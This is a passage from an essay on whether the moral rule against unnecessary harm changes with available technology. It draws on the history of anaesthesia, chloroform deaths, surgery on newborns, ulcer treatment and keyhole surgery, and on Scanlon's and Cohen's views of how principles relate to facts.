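# Whether the moral rule against unnecessary harm depends on available technology

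## What the rule against unnecessary harm says, and how tools enter it

Most people who think it wrong to hurt others still accept some hurting, such as a dentist drilling into a tooth. The rule against unnecessary harm condemns harm that did not have to happen. Versions of it appear in medical ethics, the laws of war and animal welfare law, and many people think it holds everywhere and at all times. Yet whether a harm had to happen depends on what else the person could have done, and that depends on the *setting*: the tools, skills, knowledge and established practices of a time and place. Philosophers disagree about whether new tools change only what an unchanging rule requires of people or change something in the rule itself.

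Thigh amputation is a good test because surgeons did it in 1840 and still do it. In 1840 the patient was awake. Assistants held him down on a wooden bench, and a skilled surgeon could take the leg off in under three minutes, according to History Hit's *Who was Robert Liston?*, a popular account of a London surgeon of the time. In *Anaesthesia in Surgery* (1848), Simpson gathered returns from thirty British hospitals for 1839 to 1846 and counted 107 deaths among 284 thigh amputations, or 38%. Today the patient feels no pain from the cutting. The National Vascular Registry's *2025 State of the Nation report* (2025), an audit of blood-vessel surgery in the United Kingdom, found that 8.1% of patients who had above-knee amputations in 2024 died in hospital within thirty days. The difference between the two death rates is a poor measure of anaesthesia's effect, because surgeons have also learned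 to control bleeding and infection, and the patients differ (nearly two-thirds of those who lose a leg now have diabetes).

The change in how people judge surgery without anaesthetic is easier to interpret. A surgeon who sawed through a conscious patient's thigh in 1840 was doing his job, and a good surgeon did it fast. A surgeon who did the same in a modern hospital, with anaesthetic available, would cause outrage even if the patient lived.

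Evidence from before anesthesia counts against the idea that people in 1840 minded pain less. Brown (2018), in *Surgery and Emotion*, quotes a letter that an anonymous correspondent sent to *The Lancet* in 1824, after watching surgeons remove a bladder stone from a young boy. With the boy already in the operating theatre, the surgeon decided to search for the stone again with a metal probe, then handed the probe to a colleague, who handed it to another. The boy screamed for twenty minutes before the operation proper began. The correspondent objected to the search, a great part of which "might be, or ought to be avoided", but not to operating on a conscious child, since nobody knew another way. He was applying the rule against unnecessary harm to the one part of the ordeal that somebody could have spared the boy. Ether came later. Bigelow's *Insensibility During Surgical Operations Produced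 by Inhalation* reported a thigh amputation on an insensible patient in Boston in November 1846.

### Harm, and what to compare it with

The bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum, in *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, defend a *counterfactual* account of harm: one person harms another if and only if the first person's intervention leaves the second worse off than she would have been without it. They prefer this to a *historical* account, which compares the victim's condition before and after the intervention, because the historical account misses some harms. Suppose a doctor prescribes a full dose of medicine for a sick child, but a careless pharmacist supplies only part of it, and the child improves less than she would have on the full dose. The pharmacist has harmed her even though she is better off than before, and the size of the harm is the difference between her actual recovery and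 the one she would have made on the full dose.

They also reject *noncomparative* accounts, on which harming someone means putting them in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain. This fits the case of sawing through a conscious person's leg fairly well, but it doesn't fit death. A dead person is in no state, good or bad, yet nearly everyone counts death as a harm.

The counterfactual account has awkward results of its own. Suppose a man dies of a brain aneurysm one second before a firing squad would have shot him. He loses only a second of life, so the aneurysm hardly leaves him worse off, but many writers find it absurd to deny that it harmed him. DeGrazia and Millum accept the result, and point out that nobody would have a reason to spend money on preventing the aneurysm without a way to stop the firing squad too. Their account also doesn't make every harm a wrong. A student who fairly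 takes first place in a class harms the runner-up by leaving him worse off, but does nothing wrong.

Surgery raises a harder problem. In another of their cases, an unconscious patient, Suraj, will lose his leg unless a surgeon removes an infected toe. Losing the toe leaves him better off than losing the leg, so on the counterfactual account the surgeon does him no harm on balance. But by the same reasoning, a surgeon who amputates without anaesthetic today, out of haste or spite, does no harm on balance either, as long as the patient would have died without the operation. That conclusion is wrong, and the pharmacist's case suggests why. Nobody excuses the pharmacist on the ground that part of a dose is better than none, because the relevant comparison is with the full dose. Likewise, an operation without anaesthetic today should be compared with the same operation under anaesthetic, an alternative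 that did not exist for a patient in 1840.

An action's *baseline* is the situation we compare it with, and choosing one seems to require a judgment about what the patient ought to have received. DeGrazia and Millum appeal to duty here, holding a person responsible for a harm only if she caused it or had an ethical duty to prevent it. This condition covers the pharmacist but not a neighbour who fails to offer someone a sun hat.

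A rival account builds the baseline into the definition. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) holds, roughly, that an event harms someone when it causes an outcome with lower utility (a number for how good the outcome is) than some default. The full definition is exact, but someone still has to choose the default. In one of the paper's examples, a system reads scans and decides whether to recommend surgery. A patient with a brain tumour goes without surgery and dies, and his family and the hospital dispute whether he was harmed. He was if the default is competent modern treatment, but not if it is the disease running its course. The dispute could hardly have arisen in 1840 because, as Brown notes, surgeons of the period were generally unwilling or unable to open the skull.

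Disagreement about the baseline matters much less when judging whether harm was *unnecessary*. Suppose we count the bad things an operation does to the patient (the pain, the wound, the missing limb) separately from the good it is meant to secure. Let *w* be how he would fare on that count with no operation, *w₁* how he fares if he is awake, and *w₂* how he fares under anaesthetic. The harms are *w* − *w₁* and *w* − *w₂*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *w₂* − *w₁*, which does not depend on *w*. People who disagree about the baseline can therefore still agree on which operation does less harm, and by how much, provided they use the same scale.

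### Why surgery needs the word "unnecessary"

In medical ethics, the duty not to harm is called *non-maleficence*. DeGrazia and Millum define it as the claim that harming others is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the harm always counts against an act but strong enough reasons can outweigh it. They divide it into four more concrete rules: do not cause pain or suffering; do not cause illness, injury or disability; do not deprive people of goods or opportunities to which they have a legitimate claim; do not kill. An amputation always breaks the rule against injury, and in 1840, before ether anesthesia, it also broke the rule against pain.

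A duty that forbade all harm, not only unnecessary harm, would rule out surgery. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of principles that designers might build into machines, describes a "do no harm" principle under which any action that causes any harm is wrong. The survey notes that this principle gives no clear guidance where harm is inevitable. A surgeon facing a fatal infection, for example, must either cut the patient or let them die. The eighteenth-century anatomist William Hunter, whom Brown quotes, told his students that anatomy familiarises the heart with "a sort of necessary inhumanity". Rudzicz and Saqur (2020) describe the modern duty in similar terms in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*: non-maleficence forbids treatment that is "needlessly harmful", and surgery is unusual in that it must do some temporary harm to reach its goal.

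Doctors cannot test necessity one patient at a time, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different treatment, so in practice they rely on a standard. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) cites the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who hold that non-maleficence also covers imposing *risks* of harm, and that the test in such cases is whether the doctor departed from a "standard of due care". According to the paper, modern medicine often recognises several standards of care for one condition, because trials have found a second treatment no worse than the first. A doctor who picks either has met the standard, even if this particular patient would have lived on the other one. So if keeping to due care is enough to satisfy "first, do no harm", the harm in that motto cannot be the same thing as counterfactual harm. Due care also depends on what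 is available at the time, so no standard in 1840 could have included ether.

### The rule in a form one can test

Call the actions open to a particular agent in setting *s* the *option set*, *O(s)*. Which actions really count as open is a question of its own, but the rule then takes this form. In setting *s*, the harm of an act *a*, done for an end *e*, is unnecessary if, and only if, *O(s)* contains an act *b* such that:

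- *b* secures *e* no less well than *a*;
- *b* does less harm than *a*;
- the extra cost of *b* over *a* is acceptable.

Let *E* be how well an act achieves the goal, *H* its harm, *C* its cost, and *k* the largest acceptable extra cost. An alternative *b* to act *a* meets the three conditions if *E(b)* ≥ *E(a)*, *H(b)* < *H(a)* and *C(b)* − *C(a)* ≤ *k*. The unnecessary harm in *a* is *H(a)* minus the harm of the least harmful alternative that meets all three.

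The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate the conditions. The end is saving the patient's life. Harm is scored from 0 to 100 and covers pain, injury and the lost leg, but not death, which is already counted in the chance of saving the patient. In both settings, an extra cost of up to 5 units is acceptable.

| Setting | Act | In the option set? | Chance of saving the patient | Harm | Cost | Unnecessary harm |
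|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Amputate slowly, patient awake | Yes | 60% | 95 | 1 | 10 |
| 1840 | Amputate fast, patient awake | Yes | 60% | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| 1840 | Amputate under anaesthetic | No | – | – | – | – |
| 1840 | Do not operate | Yes | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modern hospital | Amputate fast, patient awake | Yes | 90% | 85 | 1 | 45 |
| Modern hospital | Amputate under anaesthetic | Yes | 92% | 40 | 4 | 0 |
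| Modern hospital | Do not operate | Yes | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast amputation on a conscious patient does 85 units of harm in either setting. In 1840 none of that harm is unnecessary. Leaving the leg alone would be gentler but would save far fewer patients, so it fails the condition about the end, and the anaesthetic is not yet available. In the modern hospital, the anaesthetic saves slightly more patients, does 45 fewer units of harm and costs 3 units more, which is within the limit. More than half the harm of the old operation has therefore become unnecessary, though the cut itself is the same. The 1840 options include a slow amputation because of the *Lancet* correspondent. It shows that the rule could already condemn a surgeon of his day, though for less unnecessary harm.

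The rule takes the end as given. A poisoner who uses the gentlest poison that will kill his victim causes no unnecessary harm by this test, but he is still a murderer. Whether the end is worth the harm is a separate question, as is whether the patient consents.

### The argument from changing tools

This can easily lead to the much stronger claim that the rule has no fixed content. The argument below is a reconstruction whose parts are familiar, but it does not come from any one published text about surgery.

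1. In every setting, one ought not to cause unnecessary harm.
2. Harm is unnecessary if, and only if, the option set holds an alternative that secures the same end no less well, with less harm, at acceptable extra cost.
3. What the option set holds depends on the tools, skills, knowledge and practices of the setting.
4. In 1840 no alternative to amputating a conscious patient met those conditions. In a modern hospital one does.
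5. So the rule forbids amputating a conscious patient in a modern hospital and did not forbid it in 1840.
6. If what a rule forbids varies with the setting, the rule has no settled content apart from a setting.
7. So the rule against unnecessary harm has no settled content apart from a setting.

Steps 1 to 5 are hard to reject, at least for anyone willing to state the matter as a rule. The argument therefore depends on step 6, which looks false as it stands. "Pay what you owe" requires ten pounds of one person and a thousand of another, but the rule has its full content before any bill arrives, and the bill only supplies the amount.

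But a defender of the argument can reply that "unnecessary" leaves more to be settled than "owe" does. Someone must also decide how much extra burden is acceptable, which ends count and what belongs on the scale of harm. If the setting determines these things too, it does a good deal more than supply a figure. So whether anything like step 6 can be defended depends on exactly which parts of the rule the setting determines.

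### Where a setting gets into the rule

The plainest way a tool affects how the rule against unnecessary harm applies is by adding an option, as a newly invented drug does. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (Lane, 2025) discusses the refrigerator as a simple tool of this kind. Once a household had one, nobody needed to ask whether keeping food fresh still required a daily delivery of ice.

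A setting also affects how people apply the rule through their estimates of harm, which can lag behind the tools. Simpson reports that when ether arrived, many surgeons accepted that it worked but still thought it improper because they believed it made operations more dangerous. If a surgeon in the modern half of the table believed that anaesthetic cut the chance of survival from 92% to 50%, he would correctly apply the rule to a false number and conclude that cutting a conscious patient did no unnecessary harm. Simpson responded by collecting better numbers. He found 37 deaths in 145 thigh amputations under ether, or 25 in 100, compared with 38 in 100 without it.

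Surgeons still have disputes of this kind. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed 66 publications and found wide agreement that benefit to the patient is a good reason to use surgical robots, but much less agreement that the benefit exists. Some of the publications list fewer complications and shorter hospital stays as benefits, while others report little robust evidence that robots do better than keyhole or open surgery. Two surgeons with access to the same robot can therefore share every relevant moral belief and still disagree about whether a conventional operation does unnecessary harm.

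Options and estimates are matters of fact, which fits the view that the principle is fixed and only its application changes. On that view, "use an anaesthetic" is a *derived rule*, meaning it follows from the general principle and the facts of the situation.

Acceptable cost is harder to treat as a fact. Suppose a field hospital has one dose of anaesthetic left and a worse case on the way. If using the dose now costs 40 units, the awake amputation passes the test again, but only because the limit was set at 5, and no instrument measured that limit. A BMJ blog post on children who depend on medical technology shows the same difficulty in practice. It presents a paper that borrows the safety engineering standard of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". For some of these children, the choice is between a limited life away from home and a higher than usual risk of illness or death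 with their families. Better data on the risks would help the parents but would not settle how much risk a life at home is worth.

Ends can also change, sometimes without any new tool. BioEdge's *Another avenue to euthanasia* describes an editorial in which the bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Janet Radcliffe-Richards argue that dying people should be able to have general anaesthesia, which removes all sensation, as well as pain relief. Anaesthesia has traditionally accompanied surgery. If dying without awareness became an accepted aim of care, some of the distress that doctors now regard as part of dying would count as unnecessary harm, even with no new drugs. Cases like this favour the view that the principle is incomplete until a practice *specifies* it by settling which ends to pursue and what may be given up for them, which nobody could deduce from the words "avoid unnecessary harm".

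The last place tools enter the rule is the concept of harm itself. Lane contrasts the refrigerator with the mechanical ventilator, which can keep a patient's heart and lungs working after all brain function has permanently stopped. The ventilator gave doctors a new option, but it also left them unsure whether such a patient was alive or dead. Until they settled that, they could not say whether switching it off would harm the patient. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that technology changes moral concepts and values themselves, so people in different settings may not mean quite the same thing by "harm" or "necessary".

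All three of these views accept that there is a principle worth stating. *Particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles, casts doubt on step 1 of the argument. A particularist would say that the man who wrote to *The Lancet* in 1824 needed no general principle to see that the boy on the table should not have been screaming for those twenty minutes.

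## How the limits of necessary harm in surgery have moved

Comparing surgery in 1840 with surgery today leaves out the decades when surgeons had anaesthetics that sometimes killed patients. Surgeons in those decades often had the same drugs but disagreed about whether to use them to spare a patient pain. Later changes in surgery on newborns, the treatment of stomach ulcers and keyhole surgery complicate this history in other ways.

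### Ether and chloroform

Before 1846, pain limited what surgeons could attempt. The surgeon Atul Gawande (2012) explains in *Two Hundred Years of Surgery* that surgeons put speed ahead of precision because patients could bear so little pain. Even after cutting off a limb quickly, a less experienced surgeon might need another 20 or 30 minutes to tie off the blood vessels and stitch the stump. George Wilson, a professor whose foot James Syme amputated in 1843, remembered "the fingering of the sawed bone" and feeling deserted by God and man. He wrote his account four years later because opponents of anaesthetics were dismissing them as "needless luxuries".

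Most patients disagreed with those opponents. In *Operations Without Pain*, the historian Stephanie Snow (2006) reports that William Fergusson, a leading London surgeon, operated on about one in eight of his hospital patients before ether and one in three after it arrived. A dock worker whose leg had been crushed by a cask of sugar refused amputation until someone told him it would not hurt. Snow finds no sign that surgeons had become readier to recommend operations; people who would once have refused were now agreeing. *Surgical operations at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1846 and 1847*, a study of that hospital's records, found a similar rise in Boston, where women's share of the patients doubled. So ether spared people both the pain of surgery and the diseases they had endured to avoid it.

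But ether was hard to give well, as it made patients cough and sometimes struggle. British surgeons quickly switched to chloroform when Simpson introduced it in November 1847. Chloroform was easier to breathe, but it could kill without warning. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged fifteen, inhaled it near Newcastle so that a surgeon could remove a toenail. She lost consciousness in half a minute and died in about two, according to *Anesthesia*, a list of such deaths published in 1852. The London anaesthetist John Snow (1851), in *On the Administration of Chloroform*, listed other early deaths, many of them during equally minor operations, such as pulling a tooth or opening an abscess. He mostly blamed doctors who gave the drug on a handkerchief instead of through an inhaler. By 1869 Gibbons, in *Death from Chloroform*, had counted 188 recorded deaths.

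Removing a toenail causes severe pain for a short time and hardly ever kills anyone. If the only way to prevent that pain carries some risk of death, whether the pain is unnecessary depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Londoners disagreed about how much was. Between March 1853 and December 1854, seven patients died under chloroform in the city, six of them in its leading teaching hospitals. The editors of *The Lancet* wanted surgeons to keep the drug for operations in which the pain itself threatened life, or which could not succeed unless the patient kept still. Surgeons at the London Hospital used chloroform in 60% of amputations in 1852, 14% in 1853 and 9% in 1854, eight years after the first operations under ether.

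In 1854 the number of hospital patients John Snow anaesthetised fell by 17%, but the number of private patients fell by only 6%, and his private dental cases rose by 24%. Stephanie Snow infers that surgeons were reluctant to use anaesthesia, while people who could pay feared the pain of having a tooth out more than dying under the drug. That seems right, though the two groups had different operations, and nobody recorded what the hospital patients would have chosen.

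Surgeons at the same hospital could differ just as much. At St Bartholomew's in 1850, Edward Stanley used chloroform in two-thirds of his operations and William Lawrence in about a third. Arthur Lloyd did three operations, including a leg amputation, all without chloroform.

Ether was safer than chloroform and had come into surgery a year earlier. Surgeons in the northern United States soon went back to it, partly for fear that a patient's family would sue. John Warren, in *More Deaths from Chloroform* (1850), reported that doctors in his part of the country were using ether daily without harm, partly because they refused it for "trifling operations and improper cases". In the *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia* (1895), the Berlin professor Gurlt gave one year's returns from surgeons, which showed 17 deaths in 32,723 uses of chloroform, about one in 1,900. He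 judged ether ten times less dangerous, except for patients with lung disease. According to Jacob, in *The Chloroform Death-Bill for Twelve Months* (1881), most large British hospitals had returned to ether by 1876, yet soon afterwards another 25 people died under chloroform in a single year, including a child who was having a splint fitted to a leg.

### Whose pain, and how much risk

Pernick (1983), in *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery*, argues that American doctors had been trained to oppose relieving pain if doing so put life at any risk. By the middle of the century, a "conservative" school of medicine allowed them to weigh such risks against suffering, a change Pernick calls a major revolution in medical decision-making. He traces it partly to better anaesthesia and new statistics on drug safety, and partly to competition from rival healers and public complaints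 about callous doctors. If he is right, doctors gained new options but also came to accept more risk in relieving pain, and new facts about drugs were only part of the reason. Stephanie Snow doubts that this kind of weighing was new in Britain, where doctors had already argued over the risks and benefits of smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century.

The weighing also depended on how much pain surgeons thought a particular patient would feel. Coulehan (1998), summarising Pernick's book *A Calculus of Suffering*, reports that American surgeons thought women, white people and the better-off more sensitive than men, the poor, Black people and Native Americans. Hospital records show that they acted on these beliefs. In London in 1847, Fergusson gave ether to 44% of the women he operated on and 33% of the men, which fits part of this pattern. A surgeon who withheld ether from a Black labourer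 could tell himself that he was sparing the man a real danger and that the man would barely notice the pain. He would have been following the rule against unnecessary harm, but judging the man's pain by prejudice.

Some doctors doubted that the pain of childbirth was a harm at all. The London obstetrician W. Tyler Smith argued that it protected a woman's modesty and that crying out eased the pressure of the womb. Simpson thought an ordinary labour at least as painful as most operations and saw no reason to treat it differently. Better mortality figures for chloroform could not have settled this argument, because Smith and Simpson disagreed about whether the pain was worth avoiding.

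Catholic moral theologians worried less about pain than about unconsciousness. The Jesuit Thomas O'Donnell explains in *Moral Principles of Anesthesia* that the standard textbooks discussed general anaesthesia under the heading of drunkenness, because both take away a person's reason in a way he cannot quickly reverse. Doing this for pleasure was a serious sin, but it was permissible for surgery only if there was a grave cause, such as extreme pain.

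Writing after Pope Pius XII had approved of anaesthesia in a 1957 address, O'Donnell tested the textbook view that a patient needs a grave cause to be made unconscious. He considered a man who needs his appendix out and could have either a spinal injection, which would leave him awake but feeling nothing, or a general anaesthetic at about the same risk. The man's only reason for choosing the general anaesthetic is that he would prefer to be asleep. On the textbook view his choice is wrong, because the injection would deal with the pain and he has no other grave cause for unconsciousness.

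O'Donnell thought this conclusion mistaken. He accepted that early anaesthesia had been enough like drunkenness to belong with it, but held that modern anaesthesia, with its careful control, was different enough to need its own analysis. Any reasonable clinical purpose would now do, including the patient's comfort, as long as the benefit was in proportion to the risk. (Published estimates of deaths due to anaesthesia in his day ran from one in 350 to one in 4,000.)

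The spinal injection made unconsciousness avoidable, so it became harder to justify under the old teaching. But safer general anaesthesia led O'Donnell to conclude that a controlled loss of consciousness had "negligible moral impact" in the first place. His article doesn't make clear whether he was applying an old principle to better drugs or had changed his mind about what counts as a harm.

### Newborn babies

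Surgeons adopted ether within weeks of hearing about it but were much slower to adopt antisepsis. In 1867, Joseph Lister described using carbolic acid to prevent infection. Gawande quotes a surgeon who still called the theory behind it unsound nearly a decade later. He also quotes a doctor who remembered his seniors in 1880s Boston operating in coats marked with dried blood.

Newborn babies waited far longer for adequate anaesthesia. Doctors believed for decades that newborns could not feel pain, according to the review *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*. One common operation closes the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart, when it has not closed by itself after birth. A report from the 1980s found that 77% of the newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant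 does not dull pain, but it paralyses the baby, who then cannot cry or pull away.

Doctors had several reasons for operating on newborns without proper anaesthesia. Many thought a newborn's nerves were too immature to transmit pain, or assumed that an operation could not much harm a baby who would not remember it. Many also feared that strong drugs would kill a small, sick baby. The first two beliefs concern how much harm the operation does, while the third concerns the risk of preventing that harm. A doctor who held any of them could operate this way and believe that he was doing no unnecessary harm.

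In 1987 Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green published a trial that tested whether the fear about safety was justified in 16 premature babies having the operation on the ductus. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and half, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The babies without fentanyl had higher stress hormone levels for up to 24 hours after surgery. They also needed more help with breathing afterwards and had more circulatory and metabolic complications.

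Stress hormones do not prove that a baby is suffering, since a body can react to injury without any feeling. But the babies who got the drug in the trial did better, which weakened the case for withholding it even for a doctor who doubted that newborns felt pain. The trial included only sixteen babies and tested one dose in one type of operation. Anand's group then compared nitrous oxide with and without halothane, an inhaled anaesthetic, in 36 newborns having other operations, and again found lower stress hormones in those given halothane. *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain* reports that studies of stress in babies having heart surgery prompted doctors to use deeper anaesthesia there too.

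The change between 1986 and 1988 required no new invention, because fentanyl had been in use since the 1960s and ether for well over a century. A surgeon in 1840 had no anaesthetic to give his patient, whereas the doctors who paralysed babies for surgery in 1980 had the drugs but held wrong beliefs about them. How much this difference should affect a judgment of the doctors is a separate question.

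The trial did not show that more pain relief is always better for a newborn. Many premature babies who are not having surgery now receive fentanyl while on a ventilator, but *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* describes the evidence for this as conflicting. In the only multicentre randomised trial of a continuous fentanyl drip, the drug reduced sudden pain during procedures in the first three days but not the prolonged pain of ventilation. More of the babies who received it were still on the ventilator after a week.

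### Stomach ulcers

For much of the twentieth century, a person with a severe ulcer could expect to lose part of the stomach. Surgeons knew that acid kept ulcers open, so they removed much of the tissue that produced it or stimulated its production. From 1943 the American surgeon Lester Dragstedt promoted a less drastic operation, cutting the vagus nerves, which stimulate acid production. Both operations could have lasting side effects. Some patients felt faint and sweated after meals because food passed too quickly into the bowel, and others had chronic diarrhoea. But an untreated ulcer could bleed or burst, and for many patients diets and antacids had already failed.

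Cimetidine, a tablet that reduces stomach acid, reached British patients in 1976, and planned operations for ulcers became much less common. But ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drug, so a surgeon could still defend operating on the grounds that surgery was more likely to provide a lasting cure.

Ulcers turned out to come back because of an infection. For *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis and Peptic Ulceration* (1984), Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients and found a bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. This association could not show that the bacterium caused the ulcers, and many specialists were sceptical. Treatment trials gave stronger evidence. Hentschel and colleagues (1993) gave an acid-reducing drug to 104 patients whose duodenal ulcers kept returning. Half also took the antibiotics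 amoxicillin and metronidazole, and the rest took placebos. Over the next year, ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

Doctors had been prescribing both antibiotics for other infections since the early 1970s or before, but they did not know that an antibiotic could cure an ulcer. A man who lost half his stomach to ulcer surgery in 1975 may have lived near a pharmacy that stocked drugs that might have cured him. It is far from clear whether the rule should count those drugs as an option he or his surgeon had. Surgeons still operate on ulcers that burst and on some that will not stop bleeding, but removing part of the stomach to prevent an ordinary ulcer from returning is now very hard to justify.

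### Keyhole surgery

Keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through a few small cuts using a camera and long instruments, spread quickly in the late 1980s, first for removing gallbladders. *Laparoscopic versus Open Cholecystectomy for Patients with Symptomatic Cholecystolithiasis* (Keus et al., 2006) pooled 38 randomised trials with 2,338 patients. Keyhole patients left hospital about three days earlier and recovered about three weeks sooner than those who had the traditional long incision, with no significant difference in deaths or complications. On those figures, the long incision does unnecessary harm to most patients who need their gallbladder out.

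The first patients did less well. The surgeon Richard Satava recalls that patients suddenly began to demand the new operations, and that surgeons had to offer them or lose the business. Most surgeons were already established in practice and could learn only from weekend courses and brief supervision, which left patients "to suffer the brunt of the learning curve". *A Prospective Analysis of 1518 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies*, by the Southern Surgeons Club (1991), a group of American surgeons, reports a bile duct injury rate of 2.2% among the first 13 patients of each surgical team, compared with 0.1% among later patients. An operation that was gentler when done by a practised surgeon could be the worse choice for a patient whose surgeon was still learning it.

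Practice did not solve the problem with cervical cancer. The standard treatment for many women with early disease is a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and the tissue around it. By the 2010s many surgeons were doing this through keyhole incisions. Studies of past patients suggested that women who had keyhole surgery lost less blood, went home sooner and survived just as long as those who had open surgery, which made the open operation look needlessly harsh.

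The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial tested the claim about survival. *Minimally Invasive versus Abdominal Radical Hysterectomy for Cervical Cancer* (Ramirez and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 319 women randomly assigned to minimally invasive surgery and 312 assigned to open surgery. Most of the first group had conventional keyhole operations, and about one in six had a robot-assisted one. The researchers aimed to show that minimally invasive surgery was not appreciably worse, which they defined as a shortfall of no more than 7.2 percentage points in the share of women alive and free of cancer after four and a half years. The actual shortfall was 10.6 points, with 86.0% of the minimally invasive group alive and free of cancer, against 96.5% of the open group. After three years, 93.8% of the minimally invasive group and 99.0% of the open group were alive. The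 organisers stopped enrolling women early because of the difference.

Nobody has established the cause. Some surgeons suspect that the instrument that moves the womb during a keyhole operation, or the gas that inflates the abdomen, spreads cancer cells. Critics also questioned whether all the surgeons in the trial had enough experience, and whether the result holds for the smallest tumours. But the difference persisted with longer follow-up. Ramirez and colleagues reported in their final analysis in 2024 that 90.6% of the minimally invasive group were alive after four and a half years, compared with 96.2% of the open group.

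The long incision had seemed unnecessary only because surgeons believed that the keyhole operation treated the cancer equally well. When that belief proved wrong in 2018, the larger wound was again necessary for the better chance of survival, although neither operation had changed.

New tools can make an old harm unnecessary, as ether did. They can also go unused for decades, as anaesthetics did for many newborns, or prove more harmful than the alternative, as chloroform and keyhole hysterectomy did. These reversals are easiest to reconcile with a fixed principle where better evidence settled the matter, as it largely did for ulcers and cervical cancer. Other disputes are harder to explain that way. The Londoners of 1854 who wanted chloroform for dental work and the surgeons who withheld it when operating on a leg could have agreed on every death rate and still disagreed about whether the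 pain was necessary.

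## The view that the principle is fixed and only its application changes

When ether reached Britain, its supporters and opponents argued about how dangerous it was and whether patients could manage without it. Neither side needed a new moral principle. An opponent who called anaesthetics "needless luxuries" was already relying on the rule against unnecessary harm. This is some evidence for the simplest account of how surgery changed, which is that doctors in 1840 and doctors today accept the same principle and apply it to different facts.

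On this account, people easily mistake a derived rule for the principle behind it. "Operate quickly" was a good rule for surgeons when patients were conscious, because every extra minute was a minute of agony. Under anaesthetic, an extra minute does the patient little harm, while haste leads to mistakes, so a surgeon who raced through an amputation today would do unnecessary harm. The rule about speed has more or less reversed, but the reason for it is still that the patient should suffer no more than the operation requires.

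Derived rules can also revert when a technology is no longer available. Suppose a ship's surgeon runs out of anaesthetic a month from port, and a sailor will die unless his crushed leg is amputated. The surgeon would have to operate quickly while others held the man down, as surgeons did in 1840, and nobody would blame him. If the invention of ether had replaced one moral principle with another, it would be odd for the old principle to return just because a ship had run out of anaesthetic.

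### One principle with different requirements

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls this kind of position *parametric universalism* in chapter 8 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Local conditions fill in what a moral principle leaves open, just as values fill in the parameters of a formula. In Scanlon's example, failing to help a driver whose car has broken down is a serious wrong where someone stranded overnight could freeze to death, but not in a safe country with a mild climate. The same principle about helping people applies in both places. Scanlon distinguishes this from relativism, on which the principle itself would hold only for some societies.

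*Universalism in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) explains that a "universal" principle can be one that holds for everybody or one that requires the same of everybody. People who talk about universal human rights usually mean both, since they insist that all humans have the *same* rights. Parametric universalism requires only that a principle hold for everybody. For example, a patient in 1840 and a patient today have the same claim to be spared avoidable harm, though only today's patient can demand an anaesthetic.

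Scanlon's own moral theory, *contractualism*, is one way to work out what each patient can demand. Everson (2007) explains in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* that, on this theory, moral thinking aims at principles that other people with the same aim "could not reasonably reject". A patient in 1840 could object to a principle that lets surgeons amputate while the patient is awake, because of the agony. But a principle forbidding such operations would have left many people to die, and they would have had a stronger objection. A patient in a modern hospital has the same objection as the patient in 1840, but the only reason against meeting it is the trouble of calling an anaesthetist. So the modern patient can reasonably reject a principle that nobody could reasonably have rejected in 1840.

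In this example, a fairly concrete principle no longer holds, while the test for principles has stayed the same. Anyone who says that "the principle" is fixed therefore has to say which principle they mean. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still finds it appealing to put the justifiability of our actions to others at the centre of morality, but he writes that developing a specific moral theory from this idea may well have been a mistake. Parametric universalism doesn't depend on that theory, because it needs only some fixed principle whose requirements vary with the facts.

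### Cohen's argument

But perhaps the fixed principle rests on a fact too, and a new invention could change that fact. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that at least one principle must lie beyond the reach of facts. His three premises, which Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out, are roughly these:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
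2. The explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on holding even if she stopped believing the fact.
3. If the more ultimate principle also rests on a fact, one can ask the same question again, but the sequence soon ends in a principle that rests on no fact.

Cohen concludes that every principle that facts support rests on a *fact-insensitive principle*, one whose justification does not depend on any empirical fact.

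Ronzoni and Valentini discuss Cohen's own example, which is about promises, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Someone thinks people should keep their promises because others can safely pursue their projects only if promises are kept. That fact supports the rule only if we ought to help people pursue their projects. If she thinks we ought to do that because people can be happy only by pursuing their projects, she is relying on a further principle, that we should promote people's happiness. That principle may not rest on any fact.

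The rule "use an anaesthetic" takes the same steps:

- **The derived rule.** Surgeons ought to use an anaesthetic when they amputate.
- **A fact that supports it.** An anaesthetised patient does not feel the cutting, and the drug rarely kills.
- **Why that fact matters.** Surgeons ought to spare patients pain when they can do so at acceptable cost. A surgeon in 1840, who had never heard of ether, could have accepted this.
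- **A fact that supports the rule about pain.** Pain harms the person who feels it.
- **Why that fact matters.** Surgeons ought not to do unnecessary harm. A doctor who believed that some pain does patients good, as Tyler Smith believed of childbirth, could still accept this.

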